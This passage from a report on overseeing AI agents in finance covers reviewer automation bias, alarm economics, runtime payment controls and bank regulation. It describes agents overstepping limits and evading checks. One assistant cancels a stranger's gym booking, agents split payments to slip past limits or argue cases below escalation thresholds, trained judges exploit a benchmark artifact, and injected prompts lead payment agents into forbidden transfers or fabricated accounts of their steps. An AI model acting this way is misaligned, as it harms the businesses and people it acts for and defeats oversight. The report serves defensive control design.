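Careful human review is slow. Deshpande and colleagues paid $12.66 per trace for annotation that took 30 to 40 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 traces would cost about $127,000 and take at least 5,000 hours. Invoices are quicker to check, but an accounts manager who spent three minutes on each of 1,000 invoices a week would need 50 hours. At 20 seconds each, she would finish in under six hours but wouldn't have time to open the goods receipts. Requiring her to approve every payment therefore either delays payments or makes her approval a formality.

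Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. An article on the legal-information site Mondaq argues that this is a predictable response to a system that is usually right, so training people to be careful will not eliminate it. The article gives the example of a system that is right 99.7% of the time. A reviewer who handles 50 of its cases a day would receive an incorrect output about once every seven working days and have little reason to expect an error in the next case.

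The consulting firm BCG adds some organisational causes. Managers have efficiency targets that leave no time for review, and reviewers who object to an output may have to justify themselves at length. Some systems also give no evidence for their answers, so a reviewer must either research the case again or accept an answer that seems about right.

An explanation could help the accounts manager if it cites evidence she can look up, such as "receipt 5512 shows 240 cartons". If the agent writes only that the documents agree, the explanation could hurt by reassuring her without giving her anything to check, and it may leave out what decided the result. BCG points out that systems usually present only the evidence in favour of their output, and recommends a short summary of the evidence for and against it. For an invoice, the evidence against might be that the product names differ and that the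 only confirmation came from the supplier.

These accounts are plausible, but BCG relies on its consulting experience and Mondaq's article is legal commentary. Neither reports an experiment measuring how many errors reviewers miss, or whether explanations change that number. A company can measure both by inserting deliberate errors into the review queue. BCG recommends doing this, and telling reviewers afterwards if they missed one, to keep them alert.

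To test whether explanations help catch errors, the company could show the agent's explanation for a random half of the inserted errors and hide it for the rest. Detecting a rise in the share caught from 60% to 75% would take about 120 inserted errors in each half, using the formula that gave the number of test cases for a new model version. If one invoice in 100 contained an inserted error, the test would need about 24,000 invoices. The company should block payment in software on the invoices with inserted errors, so that it loses no money if one is missed.

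BCG also suggests comparing how often reviewers reject outputs with how often the system was wrong in testing. If tests found errors in 20% of outputs and reviewers reject only 5%, the reviewers are missing at least three-quarters of the errors, unless the system has improved or the live cases are easier. Mondaq's article recommends random manual checks outside the normal queue, so that reviewers cannot predict which cases will be checked. It also recommends clear backing for anyone who stops a process.

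### Ten thousand cases and 585 alarms

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoices are faulty. A checker that finds 90% of the faulty invoices raises 90 real alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound invoices, it adds 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms are real.

| Faults found | Sound cases flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Faults missed |
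|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 99% | 5% | 99 | 495 | 17% | 1 |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% | 10 |

Flagging fewer sound invoices roughly triples the share of alarms that are real, while finding nearly every fault hardly changes it. The share falls as the agent makes fewer errors. If only ten invoices in 10,000 were faulty, the first checker would raise about 509 alarms, of which nine would be real.

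The first checker still saves a lot of work. At ten minutes per case, reviewing 585 alarms takes about 98 hours, compared with almost 1,700 for all 10,000 invoices. A reviewer finds one fault in every six or seven alarms, but only one in every 100 random invoices. Whether the review is worth 98 hours depends on how much the 90 faults would have cost.

Random sampling finds few faults for the effort, since a sample of 500 invoices would contain about five. It is mainly useful for revealing kinds of fault that the checker was not built to find. It is a poor way to measure how many faults the checker misses, because a sample of 500 from the 9,415 unflagged invoices has a 58% chance of containing none of the ten faulty ones. Deliberately inserting errors and counting how many the checker misses is more efficient, provided the errors resemble real ones.

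Risk tiers focus checking on cases where faults are more likely or more expensive. Suppose 1,000 of the invoices come from new suppliers or involve changed bank details, and 60 of the 100 faults are among them. The company keeps the original checker for this group and gets 54 real alarms and 47 false ones. For the other 9,000, it uses a less sensitive setting that finds 60% of faults and flags 0.5% of sound invoices, which gives 24 real alarms and about 45 false ones. Total alarms fall from 585 to 170, but the checker now misses 22 faults instead of ten. If investigating an alarm costs $10, the company saves $4,150 and lets 12 more faults through, so the change saves money overall only if each of those faults costs less than about $350 on average.

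Escalation can reduce the load further by sending alarms to a second checker before they reach a person. If the second checker dismissed 80% of the 495 false alarms and 5% of the 90 real ones, about 185 alarms would remain, 86 of them real. Code that looks up the disputed receipt would be a better second checker than another judge using the same model.

### The price of escalation in a purchasing process

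The same trade-off arises when a company decides which of an agent's decisions to refer to a person. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, studied it on a public log of a multinational company's purchasing process, with 251,734 cases from order to payment. They described each situation by the latest activity, the type of item, whether the invoice needed a goods receipt, the amount of money, and whether a person or a system had acted. This gave 668 situations. Their rule refers a decision to a person if any of three conditions holds:

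- The situation occurred fewer than 50 times in the past.
- The amounts involved are usually high.
- Past cases continued in too many different ways.

They measured the third condition by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of past cases that took each possible next step. H is 0 if every case took the same step and 2 bits if cases split evenly among four steps. Changes to the approval of an order had the highest entropy, at 3.19 bits.

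Pal and Bhattacharya then simulated an agent that always took the most common past step unless the rule referred the decision to a person. They built it from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. A case counted as safely completed if every step the agent took matched what had happened next.

| Highest entropy at which the agent may act | Decisions referred to a person, per case | Cases safely completed | Completed with no referral or mismatch |
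|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Tightening the limit from 2.25 to 2.0 bits requires about eight more human decisions for each additional case completed safely, and tightening it again to 1.5 bits requires about 13. If a human decision costs $4, each additional safe case costs about $33 in the first step and about $51 in the second. A company could use these figures to stop tightening the limit when an additional safe case would cost more than a failed one.

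An agent can take most steps alone and still need a person's help in many cases. In the full log, a limit of 2.0 bits would let the agent take 72% of decisions alone, but only half of the cases would run from start to finish without a person. At 1.5 bits, the figures are 53% and 7%. Much of the difference comes from 33 common situations, mostly around creating orders and recording receipts and invoices. They account for 13% of decisions in the test cases, but 69% of those cases include at least one of them. Making these situations more predictable could save more human work than improving the agent everywhere.

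The percentages are weak evidence of how a language-model agent would perform. The simulated agent read no documents, and the test counted any departure from the historical next step as an error, even if it was harmless. It also counted every decision referred to a person as correct. If people get 5% of those decisions wrong, a case with three referrals has about a 14% chance of containing a human mistake. Pal and Bhattacharya accept that their test cannot replace one on a deployed system. A company can still use their test to estimate the human workload from its existing log before it buys an agent.

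### When the check becomes the target

A check can lose its value when people or models learn to satisfy it directly. Xu and Gao show this by training two small models on the answer key for the text-game runs. Both found at least 99.7% of the faulty steps, about 41 percentage points more than GPT-4.1. But a judge could find the error by looking for the last step with any written reasoning, because the benchmark's method of planting errors inadvertently cut off the agent's reasoning after the faulty step.

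When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 98 to 99 points and the larger model's by 31 to 36. Before training, the same text had lowered the larger model's accuracy by less than five points. The answer-key training had taught the models to rely on where the text stopped, a flaw that was not visible in their near-perfect scores.

Training a specialised judge can still be worthwhile. *AgenTracer* reports that its small trained model beat much larger general models on Who&When. But a company that trains or tunes a judge on planted faults should test it on natural ones. On another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, a word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 both located 50% of the failures. The classifier located 66% of the planted failures and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48% of the planted failures and 55% of the natural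 ones.

Human reviewers can learn the same kind of shortcut. If every inserted error is an unfamiliar supplier name, the accounts manager will learn to spot strange names and may still miss a wrong quantity. If her manager turns the expected rejection rate into a quota, she can meet it by rejecting invoices at random. The company should base inserted errors on past mistakes, reserve some test cases that are never used for tuning, and compare the scores with errors found in other ways, such as through suppliers' complaints.

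## Checking actions before they take effect

A runtime control is a check outside the model that can allow, block or escalate an action before it takes effect. The $1,000 approval limit in the invoice example is a simple runtime control. A checker that reads the trace after the company has paid cannot stop the payment, though it may help the company recover the money.

### Between the request and the payment

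An agent can move money only by writing a tool call, which is structured text such as "pay $1,200 to the account on file for invoice 7731", for ordinary software to carry out. A runtime control checks the call before the software acts on it. The check does not depend on why the agent made the request, so it works equally well whether the agent's stated reasoning is faithful, misleading or missing. It can also catch slips that happen after sound reasoning. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, notes that an agent may reason correctly about a trade and then get a unit conversion wrong in the instruction.

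*Faramesh* (2026) proposes a control that checks actions before they take effect, and sets three requirements for it. The control must give the same verdict whenever the action, policy and circumstances are the same. No action may be carried out without passing through it. If the check itself fails, the control must deny or defer the action. Under this last requirement, a company that handles 1,000 invoices a week would pay about 200 of them late if the software that applies the rules were down for a day.

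According to SC Media's *The API was built for applications*, a member of a Melbourne gym asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a class. The assistant found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and could not undo the cancellation.

The control also needs facts to test, and the agent's own account is a poor source for them. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, relies only on tool results and what the user wrote, so a false statement by the user could still cause a wrong verdict. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies each policy's code in advance but uses a language model to fill in the facts that the code tests, so correct code can still give a wrong verdict.

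### A $3,800 payment, step by step

*Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol for authorising transactions, gives a hypothetical example in which a company's procurement agent pays for cloud services.

1. Jane, acting for the company, authorises the agent to pay for approved cloud services, up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 per month.
2. The agent proves that it is the registered agent and receives a credential for the session. With this it can review invoices and propose payments, but not pay.
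3. The agent requests a payment of $3,800.
4. The control checks the request against the company's policy and Jane's authorisation. It ties its decision to a fingerprint of the exact transaction.
5. It reserves $3,800 of the month's $25,000.
6. It issues a second credential that works only once, and the payment service uses this up in making the payment.
7. It seals the events and the final outcome in a record.

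The fingerprint in step 4 prevents anyone from changing the payment after approval. If the agent replaces the account number, the fingerprint no longer matches and the payment fails. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are tying approvals to the exact amount, recipient and account for this reason. When a payment needs two approvers, *Provable Compliance* requires both approvals to carry the same fingerprint, so that one person can't approve $3,800 while the other approves $8,300.

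The reservation in step 5 matters when requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has already spent $20,000 this month and makes two requests for $3,800 at once. Either one alone would keep the total within the limit, at $23,800, but together they would bring it to $27,600. Once the control reserves the first $3,800, only $1,200 remains, so it blocks the second request.

*AESP* (2026), another proposed protocol, runs eight checks on each payment, covering the payment's amount, cumulative limits and the balance that would remain. The company can also require a person to review an agent's first payment under a policy. If an agent has several policies, a payment needs to satisfy only one. A manager who adds an emergency policy with a $10,000 limit therefore raises the agent's limit for everything that policy covers, even if older policies are stricter. *AESP* requires a person to authorise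 any change that widens an agent's permissions.

### Five transfers of $1,000

In August 2026, the analyst firm Forrester proposed five hypothetical tests of a company's controls on agents. The tests reflect the firm's opinion, not trials of products. In the first, a policy caps each transaction at $1,000, and an agent asked to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000 each. This is a larger version of the split invoice in the earlier example of collective rule-breaking.

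| Transfer | Verdict with a $1,000 limit per transfer | Total paid under that limit | Verdict with a $1,000 limit per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Allow | $1,000 | Allow |
| Second | Allow | $2,000 | Block |
| Third | Allow | $3,000 | Block |
| Fourth | Allow | $4,000 | Block |
| Fifth | Allow | $5,000 | Block |

Every transfer passes the first check, and the company pays $5,000 under a rule meant to stop payments above $1,000. The second check adds each transfer to what the company has already paid on the invoice. It stops the second transfer because the total would reach $2,000.

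The first $1,000 has still been paid. To prevent that payment too, the control has to compare the limit with the invoice amount instead of the transfer amount. It would then refer the $5,000 invoice to a person at the first request.

A limit per invoice depends on a reliable invoice number. If the agent supplies the number, it could label the five transfers as five different invoices, by mistake or otherwise. The payment system should therefore accept only numbers in the company's own invoice register, and look up the amount owed there. It must also reserve each amount before it checks the next request, or it would check five simultaneous transfers against a total of zero.

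Forrester describes a stricter remedy from vendors of process software, which allows only one payment process per invoice number. The agent then can't pay an invoice twice, however many processes it starts. But if a supplier delivers 200 cartons now and 40 next week, the company may want to make two payments on one invoice. A cumulative limit allows both payments as long as their total stays within it.

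### A correct check on the wrong number

Purchases on separate invoices need to be totalled another way, such as by day. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend $100 per purchase and $250 per day. It makes three $90 purchases, each within the first limit, but spends $270 in total, exceeding the daily limit.

A control can also check the right total too early. In Kurady and colleagues' insurance example, a manager must review any applicant with more than $250,000 in losses over five years. The first document shows $210,000, so the control lets the application continue without a referral. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but the control doesn't run again, so the insurer automatically issues a quote to an applicant with $285,000 in losses. In the invoice process, an agent might add a delivery charge after the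 approval check. The remedy is to check the final amount again just before the payment system releases the money.

The number itself may be misleading if other agents have changed it. In a third example, an insurer must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines. The first agent finds four. Others then correct an address, remove a duplicate claim and judge a difference in floor area too small to matter. The control counts one exception and does not escalate the application, although no agent had the authority to decide against escalation.

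Kurady and colleagues, most of whom work for the vendor RunCtrl, propose that the control recount the exceptions from the original evidence. This would stop agents from using their own reasoning to bring a case below the threshold. But if the control counted every exception the first agent raised, it would send people many cases that later agents had corrected properly. In the paper's example, the difference in floor area falls within the policy's own 5% tolerance, and a duplicate claim is not a second loss. The control could instead refer only the cases where an agent's judgement, rather than a fixed rule, brought the count below three.

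### Where to put the control

Companies can place controls at several points, and the placement determines what information a control has and how much freedom the agent keeps. Forrester surveys designs that vendors sell, and the main ones compare as follows.

| Design | What it examines | What it misses | Cost in autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-authored process model | The stage a case has reached and the result of each task | Faults inside a task; situations the designer did not foresee | High: the agent works only within set tasks |
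| Review of the agent's plan | The intended steps, taken together | Changes after approval; agents that do not disclose a plan | Moderate: the agent must commit to a plan |
| Permission checks at the tool | Each tool call and its details | Combined effects, unless the control stores totals | Low for permitted actions |
| Narrow identities and credentials | Who is asking and which systems it may use | Misuse of access that the agent properly holds | Low within the agent's job |
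| Stopping a run on unusual behaviour | Actions as they happen, compared with past behaviour | Harm that looks normal or happens before the alarm | Low, except when a false alarm stops a sound run |

In a human-authored process model, people build the approval points and deadlines into the process, so the agent cannot skip them. *STAGE* (2026) tests this kind of design on public and banking workflows. Ordinary software follows a fixed map of the policy, gives the language model one bounded task at a time, checks the result and chooses the next step. A matching agent in such a system could judge whether two descriptions of a carton mean the same product, but it could not skip the goods receipt. Forrester also describes a variant in which the vendor's own agents write a new plan for each request and give the company's agent one approved step at a time. Forrester objects that this removes the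 agent's ability to plan, which may be why the company bought the agent.

Reviewing the plan has an advantage in the split-payment case, because the control can check all five transfers before the first one is sent. It can block the plan, send it to a person or restrict what the agent may do. However, the software has to convert plans into a standard form to compare them with a policy, which is difficult when an agent can describe the same plan in many ways. The plan also has to stay the same after the review. If a matching agent finds that the purchase order is missing, it will need a new plan, which will have to be reviewed too.

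Permission checks at the tool do not need the agent's cooperation, so a company can use them even on an agent it rents, as long as the agent has to go through the company's systems. They work less well for rules that depend on earlier events. *ActPlane* (2026) compared five enforcement systems, including its own, on 190 recorded runs. Of its 38 rules, 18 concerned more than one event, such as running tests before submitting code. Systems that checked one tool call at a time did worse on these rules because they kept no record of what had happened before.

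Narrow credentials can keep any one agent from completing a payment alone. PYMNTS describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same transfer. If the payment agent's credential only lets it propose payments, a deceptive email cannot make it release funds, though the agent could still propose a payment to the wrong account.

Forrester found only a few vendors whose products stop an agent partway through a run when it behaves unusually. These controls compare the agent's actions with its past behaviour, so five transfers of $1,000 may look normal to them. Stopping a run can also leave a case half finished. If the control stops the agent after it pays an invoice but before it marks the invoice as paid, someone may pay it again.

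Forrester recommends combining these designs because no single vendor covers everything, but adding controls also adds rules that can be wrong. *SoK* explains that a loose policy lets large unauthorised payments through, while a strict one stops agents from doing legitimate work. Sending every doubtful case to a person shifts the problem to reviewers who may already be approving too quickly.

### Facts left out of an approval request

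Forrester's own account of process software contains an answer to the first of its five tests, though it calls all five unsolved. Keeping a count would solve two others. In one, a support agent opens 200 customer records through separate permitted queries and compiles them into a database that nobody has the right to export. A limit on records per customer request would catch this, whereas a daily limit might stop an agent that had legitimately served 200 customers. In the other, a policy allows one message per customer per day, and five agents for five product lines each send one. A counter shared by all the agents would stop the second message.

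A fourth test is harder to check with a rule. A user asks for the cheapest hosting provider that meets the company's rules, and the agent recommends one that costs 40% more because its service can be running sooner. A rule could compare the recommendation with the cheapest acceptable quote, but someone would have to write it for this request. On the next request, the agent might give too much weight to something other than speed.

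The remaining test is the approval request, described earlier, that omits a vendor's pending litigation and failed audit. A payment request can leave out facts in the same way. Suppose the payment agent asks the accounts manager to approve $1,200 for the packaging supplier and correctly reports that the order, receipt and invoice agree. It omits that the supplier's bank details were changed yesterday in response to an email and that nobody has phoned the supplier to confirm.

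The payment passes every check, but the money may still go to a fraudster. The amount is within every cumulative limit, the agent is registered, the manager has the authority to approve, and the fingerprint matches the payment she approved. A lower limit would not help, since the payment already went to a person for approval. A second approver who read the same message would probably approve it too.

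Part of the remedy is to have ordinary software, not the agent, assemble the approval request. The software could check the supplier register for when the bank account was last changed and who confirmed the change, and show both beside the amount. This works only for facts that someone thought to list and that the company stores in a form software can read. A failed audit may be in the supplier register, but a lawsuit may appear only in a news report. Architecture & Governance's *Why AI Governance Must Move From Policy to Action Architecture* makes the general point that a control outside the model can validate only what the surrounding system sends it. When the relevant facts can't all be listed in advance, someone still has to look for what the request leaves out.

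### Singapore's SAFR white paper

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a white paper on runtime controls, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the eight companies that helped develop it: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. JPMorganChase's letter on checking key intermediate steps dates from the same month.

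SAFR checks each decision an agent makes before it is carried out. The agent submits its proposed action in a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components that handle the envelope. The first confirms that the request comes from a registered agent. The second supplies the relevant rules from the law, the institution's policies and the customer's instructions. The third reaches a verdict, and the fourth records it in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.

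The verdict can be to execute the action, execute it but flag it for review, hold it for a person's approval, or deny it. Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, quotes the five factors that guide the choice: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how badly it could affect customers, how sensitive it is for regulators, and whether it is unusual. A payment to a bank account that changed yesterday would presumably count as unusual and go to a person for approval. Executing an action and flagging it for review makes sense for a draft report that someone can withdraw, but offers little protection for an irreversible payment.

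The log Boksic describes must hold the envelope, the authorisation the engine checked the action against, the rules it applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. An auditor could use these entries to tell whether a bad payment went through because a rule was missing or because the control received false information.

The second possibility is a real weakness because the agent may write the envelope itself, in which case the "why" is only its stated reasoning. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a malicious instruction hidden in the agent's input could lead the agent to fabricate a consistent account of its steps. He recommends comparing that account with an independent record of the agent's requests. His employer, Treblle, sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is sound regardless of who supplies them.

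Fintech News Singapore reports two ways to implement SAFR. An institution can build SAFR into an agent, which then produces a record before each action, or run a gateway that intercepts requests from its existing agents. A gateway suits a rented agent that doesn't produce these records, though it may receive less information about the evidence behind a request.

SAFR is a proposal. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it is not regulatory guidance, does not state what supervisors expect and does not indicate what future guidance will contain. Institutions that want to use it have to build or buy the components. MAS reports that companies have applied it to payments, wealth management and client communications, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) lists the benefits MAS mentions, such as faster compliance reviews. These claims come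 without figures on errors or losses, so they are weak evidence that the checkpoints work.

### Measured results

Some similar controls do have measured results, and *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest test. Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, ran a public contest in which people tried to persuade a payment agent at a simulated bank to send money to recipients outside its policy. He then replayed the 4,371 attacks on 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In half of the test conditions, ordinary code checked each transfer against the policy before execution.

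On the three levels of the contest where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, models without the check made forbidden transfers in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18%. With the check, they made none in 69,297 runs. The check still let 25,370 payments through and refused only 187 of 25,640 transfer requests. On another level, the policy allowed no payments but the instructions told the model to attempt them anyway. Models without the check made payments in 5,362 of 22,320 runs, and the check stopped all 9,385 attempts when it was in place.

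Zero forbidden transfers is close to the expected result when code checks recipients against a list and the researcher counts transfers to recipients outside that same list. It shows that the check worked as designed and that the agents found no way around it. The 140 forbidden transfers are more informative because they indicate how much there was to prevent, but two of the 790 contest sessions on these levels produced half of them.

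The check also could not determine whether a permitted recipient was owed the money. On the strictest of the three levels, 809 of 1,293 attacks led all 14 models to request a payment, and each payment went to the approved recipient. Uchibeke does not judge whether those payments were legitimate. A dishonest supplier on a company's approved list could use such an attack to collect money it was not owed, so the company still has to compare each payment with the order and the receipt.

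*APEX* (2026) tested a budget limit on agents that pay for online services. Total spending fell from $550 to $400, and the system blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a payment authorisation. However, in the ordinary scenario the budget ran out after ten requests and the other half failed, so part of the saving came from refusing normal purchases. The check raised the average time per request from 8 to 87 milliseconds, a delay that would not matter for an invoice.

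An agent can still complete its task after one of its actions is blocked. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translated airline and retail policies into formal rules and applied them to agents on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. When agents attempted something the rules forbade, enforcement improved compliance and preserved task success. For example, an agent that cannot issue a refund to a new card may refund the original card instead.

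All of these tests took place in simulations or on benchmarks, and they do not measure how much money such controls save a business or how many proper payments they hold up. A company can estimate the number held up by running its past payments through a proposed rule. If a weekly limit per supplier would have stopped 3% of last year's 52,000 payments, someone would have had to review about 30 a week. The estimate leaves out how an agent would respond to being blocked, for instance by trying again with a smaller amount.

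## What regulators and the law ask for

Laws and supervisors require or recommend some of the checks described so far. Their rules cover the outcome, the records of the steps behind it, the reasons a company gives the person affected, and human oversight. Many more of these rules apply to a bank whose agent assesses loan applications than to a company whose agent matches invoices, so most of the examples here come from banking.

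### What validation meant under SR 11-7

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on the risks of using models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number. It divided model validation into ongoing monitoring, outcomes analysis and an evaluation of the model's conceptual soundness.

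Suppose a bank scores applicants with a formula that adds points for income and years in the same job, and subtracts 40 points for a missed payment. A reviewer evaluates conceptual soundness by examining the formula's design, including why a missed payment subtracts 40 points and whether the data support that figure. Ongoing monitoring checks that the formula still works as intended when customers, products or the economy change. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with results, such as the expected and actual number of defaults among borrowers with a score of 600.

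Generative models make conceptual soundness hard to evaluate. If a language model assesses the application instead, a reviewer has no equivalent of the 40 points to examine. Nobody decided how much a missed payment should count, and the provider trained the model for general use, not for this bank's loans. The agent might state that "the missed payment outweighs the long employment". Unlike the points in the formula, which are the actual calculation, that sentence is the model's account of one case and may not reflect how it reached its decision.

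SR 11-7 partly addressed a similar problem. Vendors often kept their models' code secret, so the guidance advised banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and observing the output) and on benchmarking against other models. A bank can do both with a language model. It can also review the parts it designed itself, such as the prompt, the tools and the limits on what the agent may decide. Monitoring and outcomes analysis do not require seeing the model's computation, although a provider's update can make earlier results out of date.

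### The April 2026 replacement

US regulators have withdrawn that guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 17 April, announces replacement guidance from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It still covers conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis, but excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving".

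The guidance can cover one part of a process and not another. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The bank's scoring formula would probably count as a model. An agent that reads the applicant's payslips does not, and neither does a fixed rule that sends every loan above $50,000 to a loan officer. But the formula uses the income that the agent reads from the payslips, so if the agent misreads it, even a well-validated formula will produce a wrong score.

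The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The OCC states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, and it expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. However, KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors can still criticise a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative and agentic AI remain subject to the general expectations for risk management.

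In the April bulletin, the agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". They had not yet issued it on 9 July, when the consulting firm CRA discussed the plan in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a different request, which the FDIC has published. That request mentions agentic AI but is about how the FDIC examines banks' information technology.

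US bank examiners have been asking banks how they use AI in areas such as lending and whether it can reach data beyond its authorised limits, according to a June Reuters report carried by CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were also asking whether banks could track and audit agents' decisions, Reuters reported in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, a bank needs good records of its agents' steps, even though no AI-specific guidance from these agencies required them.

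### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI, mainly generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for the technologies they previously called artificial intelligence, so the title does not refer to machines that surpass people.

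The main principle is that controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, even when the technology is simple. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for sorting uses into four risk tiers: the consequences of the decision, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance.

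The OCC places real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the one below, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The same model could therefore fall into either tier, depending on whether it refuses loans by itself or drafts recommendations for a loan officer. Steptoe points out that a change in an agent's authority can alter its risk even if the model stays the same. A bank that raised its payment agent's limit from $1,000 to $10,000 would have reason to reassess the agent.

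The framework touches on all four kinds of rule. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions. A trace showing the data an agent read, the tools it called and the approvals it received would provide much of what is needed.

The explainability factor concerns whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that is sufficient for legal uses, such as the notice a bank sends when it refuses credit. The agent's stated reasoning would not be enough by itself, because the notice has to give the actual reasons for the refusal.

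National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that human reviewers need enough expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop an action. Clicking a button to approve is not enough. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a high volume of approvals may undermine oversight. For example, an accounts manager might have only 20 seconds to review each invoice.

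On outcomes, the OCC is concerned about false statements to customers, for example about fees or interest rates. Legal 500 reports that after such an error, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and independently verify that it has put things right. To do this, the bank must be able to find the relevant cases in its records, so concern about outcomes is also a reason to record steps.

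The OCC also recognises that a single validation before launch may not be enough when outputs vary between runs or the provider changes the model. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may have to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Greenberg Traurig lists model judges among the testing methods the OCC mentions, although such judges miss many faults in long traces.

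A bank that buys an agent from a vendor generally remains accountable for the risks of using it. Greenberg Traurig notes that the vendor may depend on a model from another company that the bank has no contract with. National Law Review reports that banks should consider whether their contracts require notice of material changes and let them see enough of what a vendor's agents do.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, but it is a useful guide to what an examiner may ask. Steptoe also mentions a September 2026 framework from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which gives state examiners a similar risk-based approach.

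### Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

Singapore's main AI guidelines cover generative AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued the *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. The parts on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capabilities follow a year later.

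A bank must first work out who oversees its AI and how it manages the risks. It then has another year to prepare the controls on individual systems, which apply from development to retirement. In the November 2025 draft, these included explainability, human oversight, testing and monitoring. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), an overview of that draft, describes the approach as proportionate to the risk.

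Breaching guidelines of this kind is not an offence in Singapore, but how well an institution follows them can affect the authority's assessment of its risk. The guidelines therefore carry more weight than SAFR, the white paper on runtime controls, which does not state what supervisors expect.

Outside finance, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends limiting what agents can access and do, making people meaningfully accountable for them, and adding technical controls. It also recommends that people approve certain high-stakes or irreversible actions, which is similar to the $1,000 approval limit. The framework would suit the invoice company, which is not a financial institution.

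The Financial Stability Board (FSB) set out 12 practices in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report dated 10 June. Four concern governance across the whole organisation and eight the management of AI systems over their life cycle. At a July event, the FSB described the practices as a reference for boards and senior managers, not an international standard. The FSB announced in the consultation report that a final report would follow later in the year.

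In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors and advises institutions to compare their governance with them and keep a central inventory of their AI systems. JPMorgan Chase's response to the consultation lists the bank's own governance practices, the first of which is keeping agents' actions attributable and traceable. Even if the FSB adopts the bank's recommendation on key intermediate steps, national authorities can choose whether to follow it.

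### Logs and oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except when used to detect financial fraud. An agent that matches a company's invoices with its purchase orders would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
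|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, which develops the system | The system can automatically record events while it operates |
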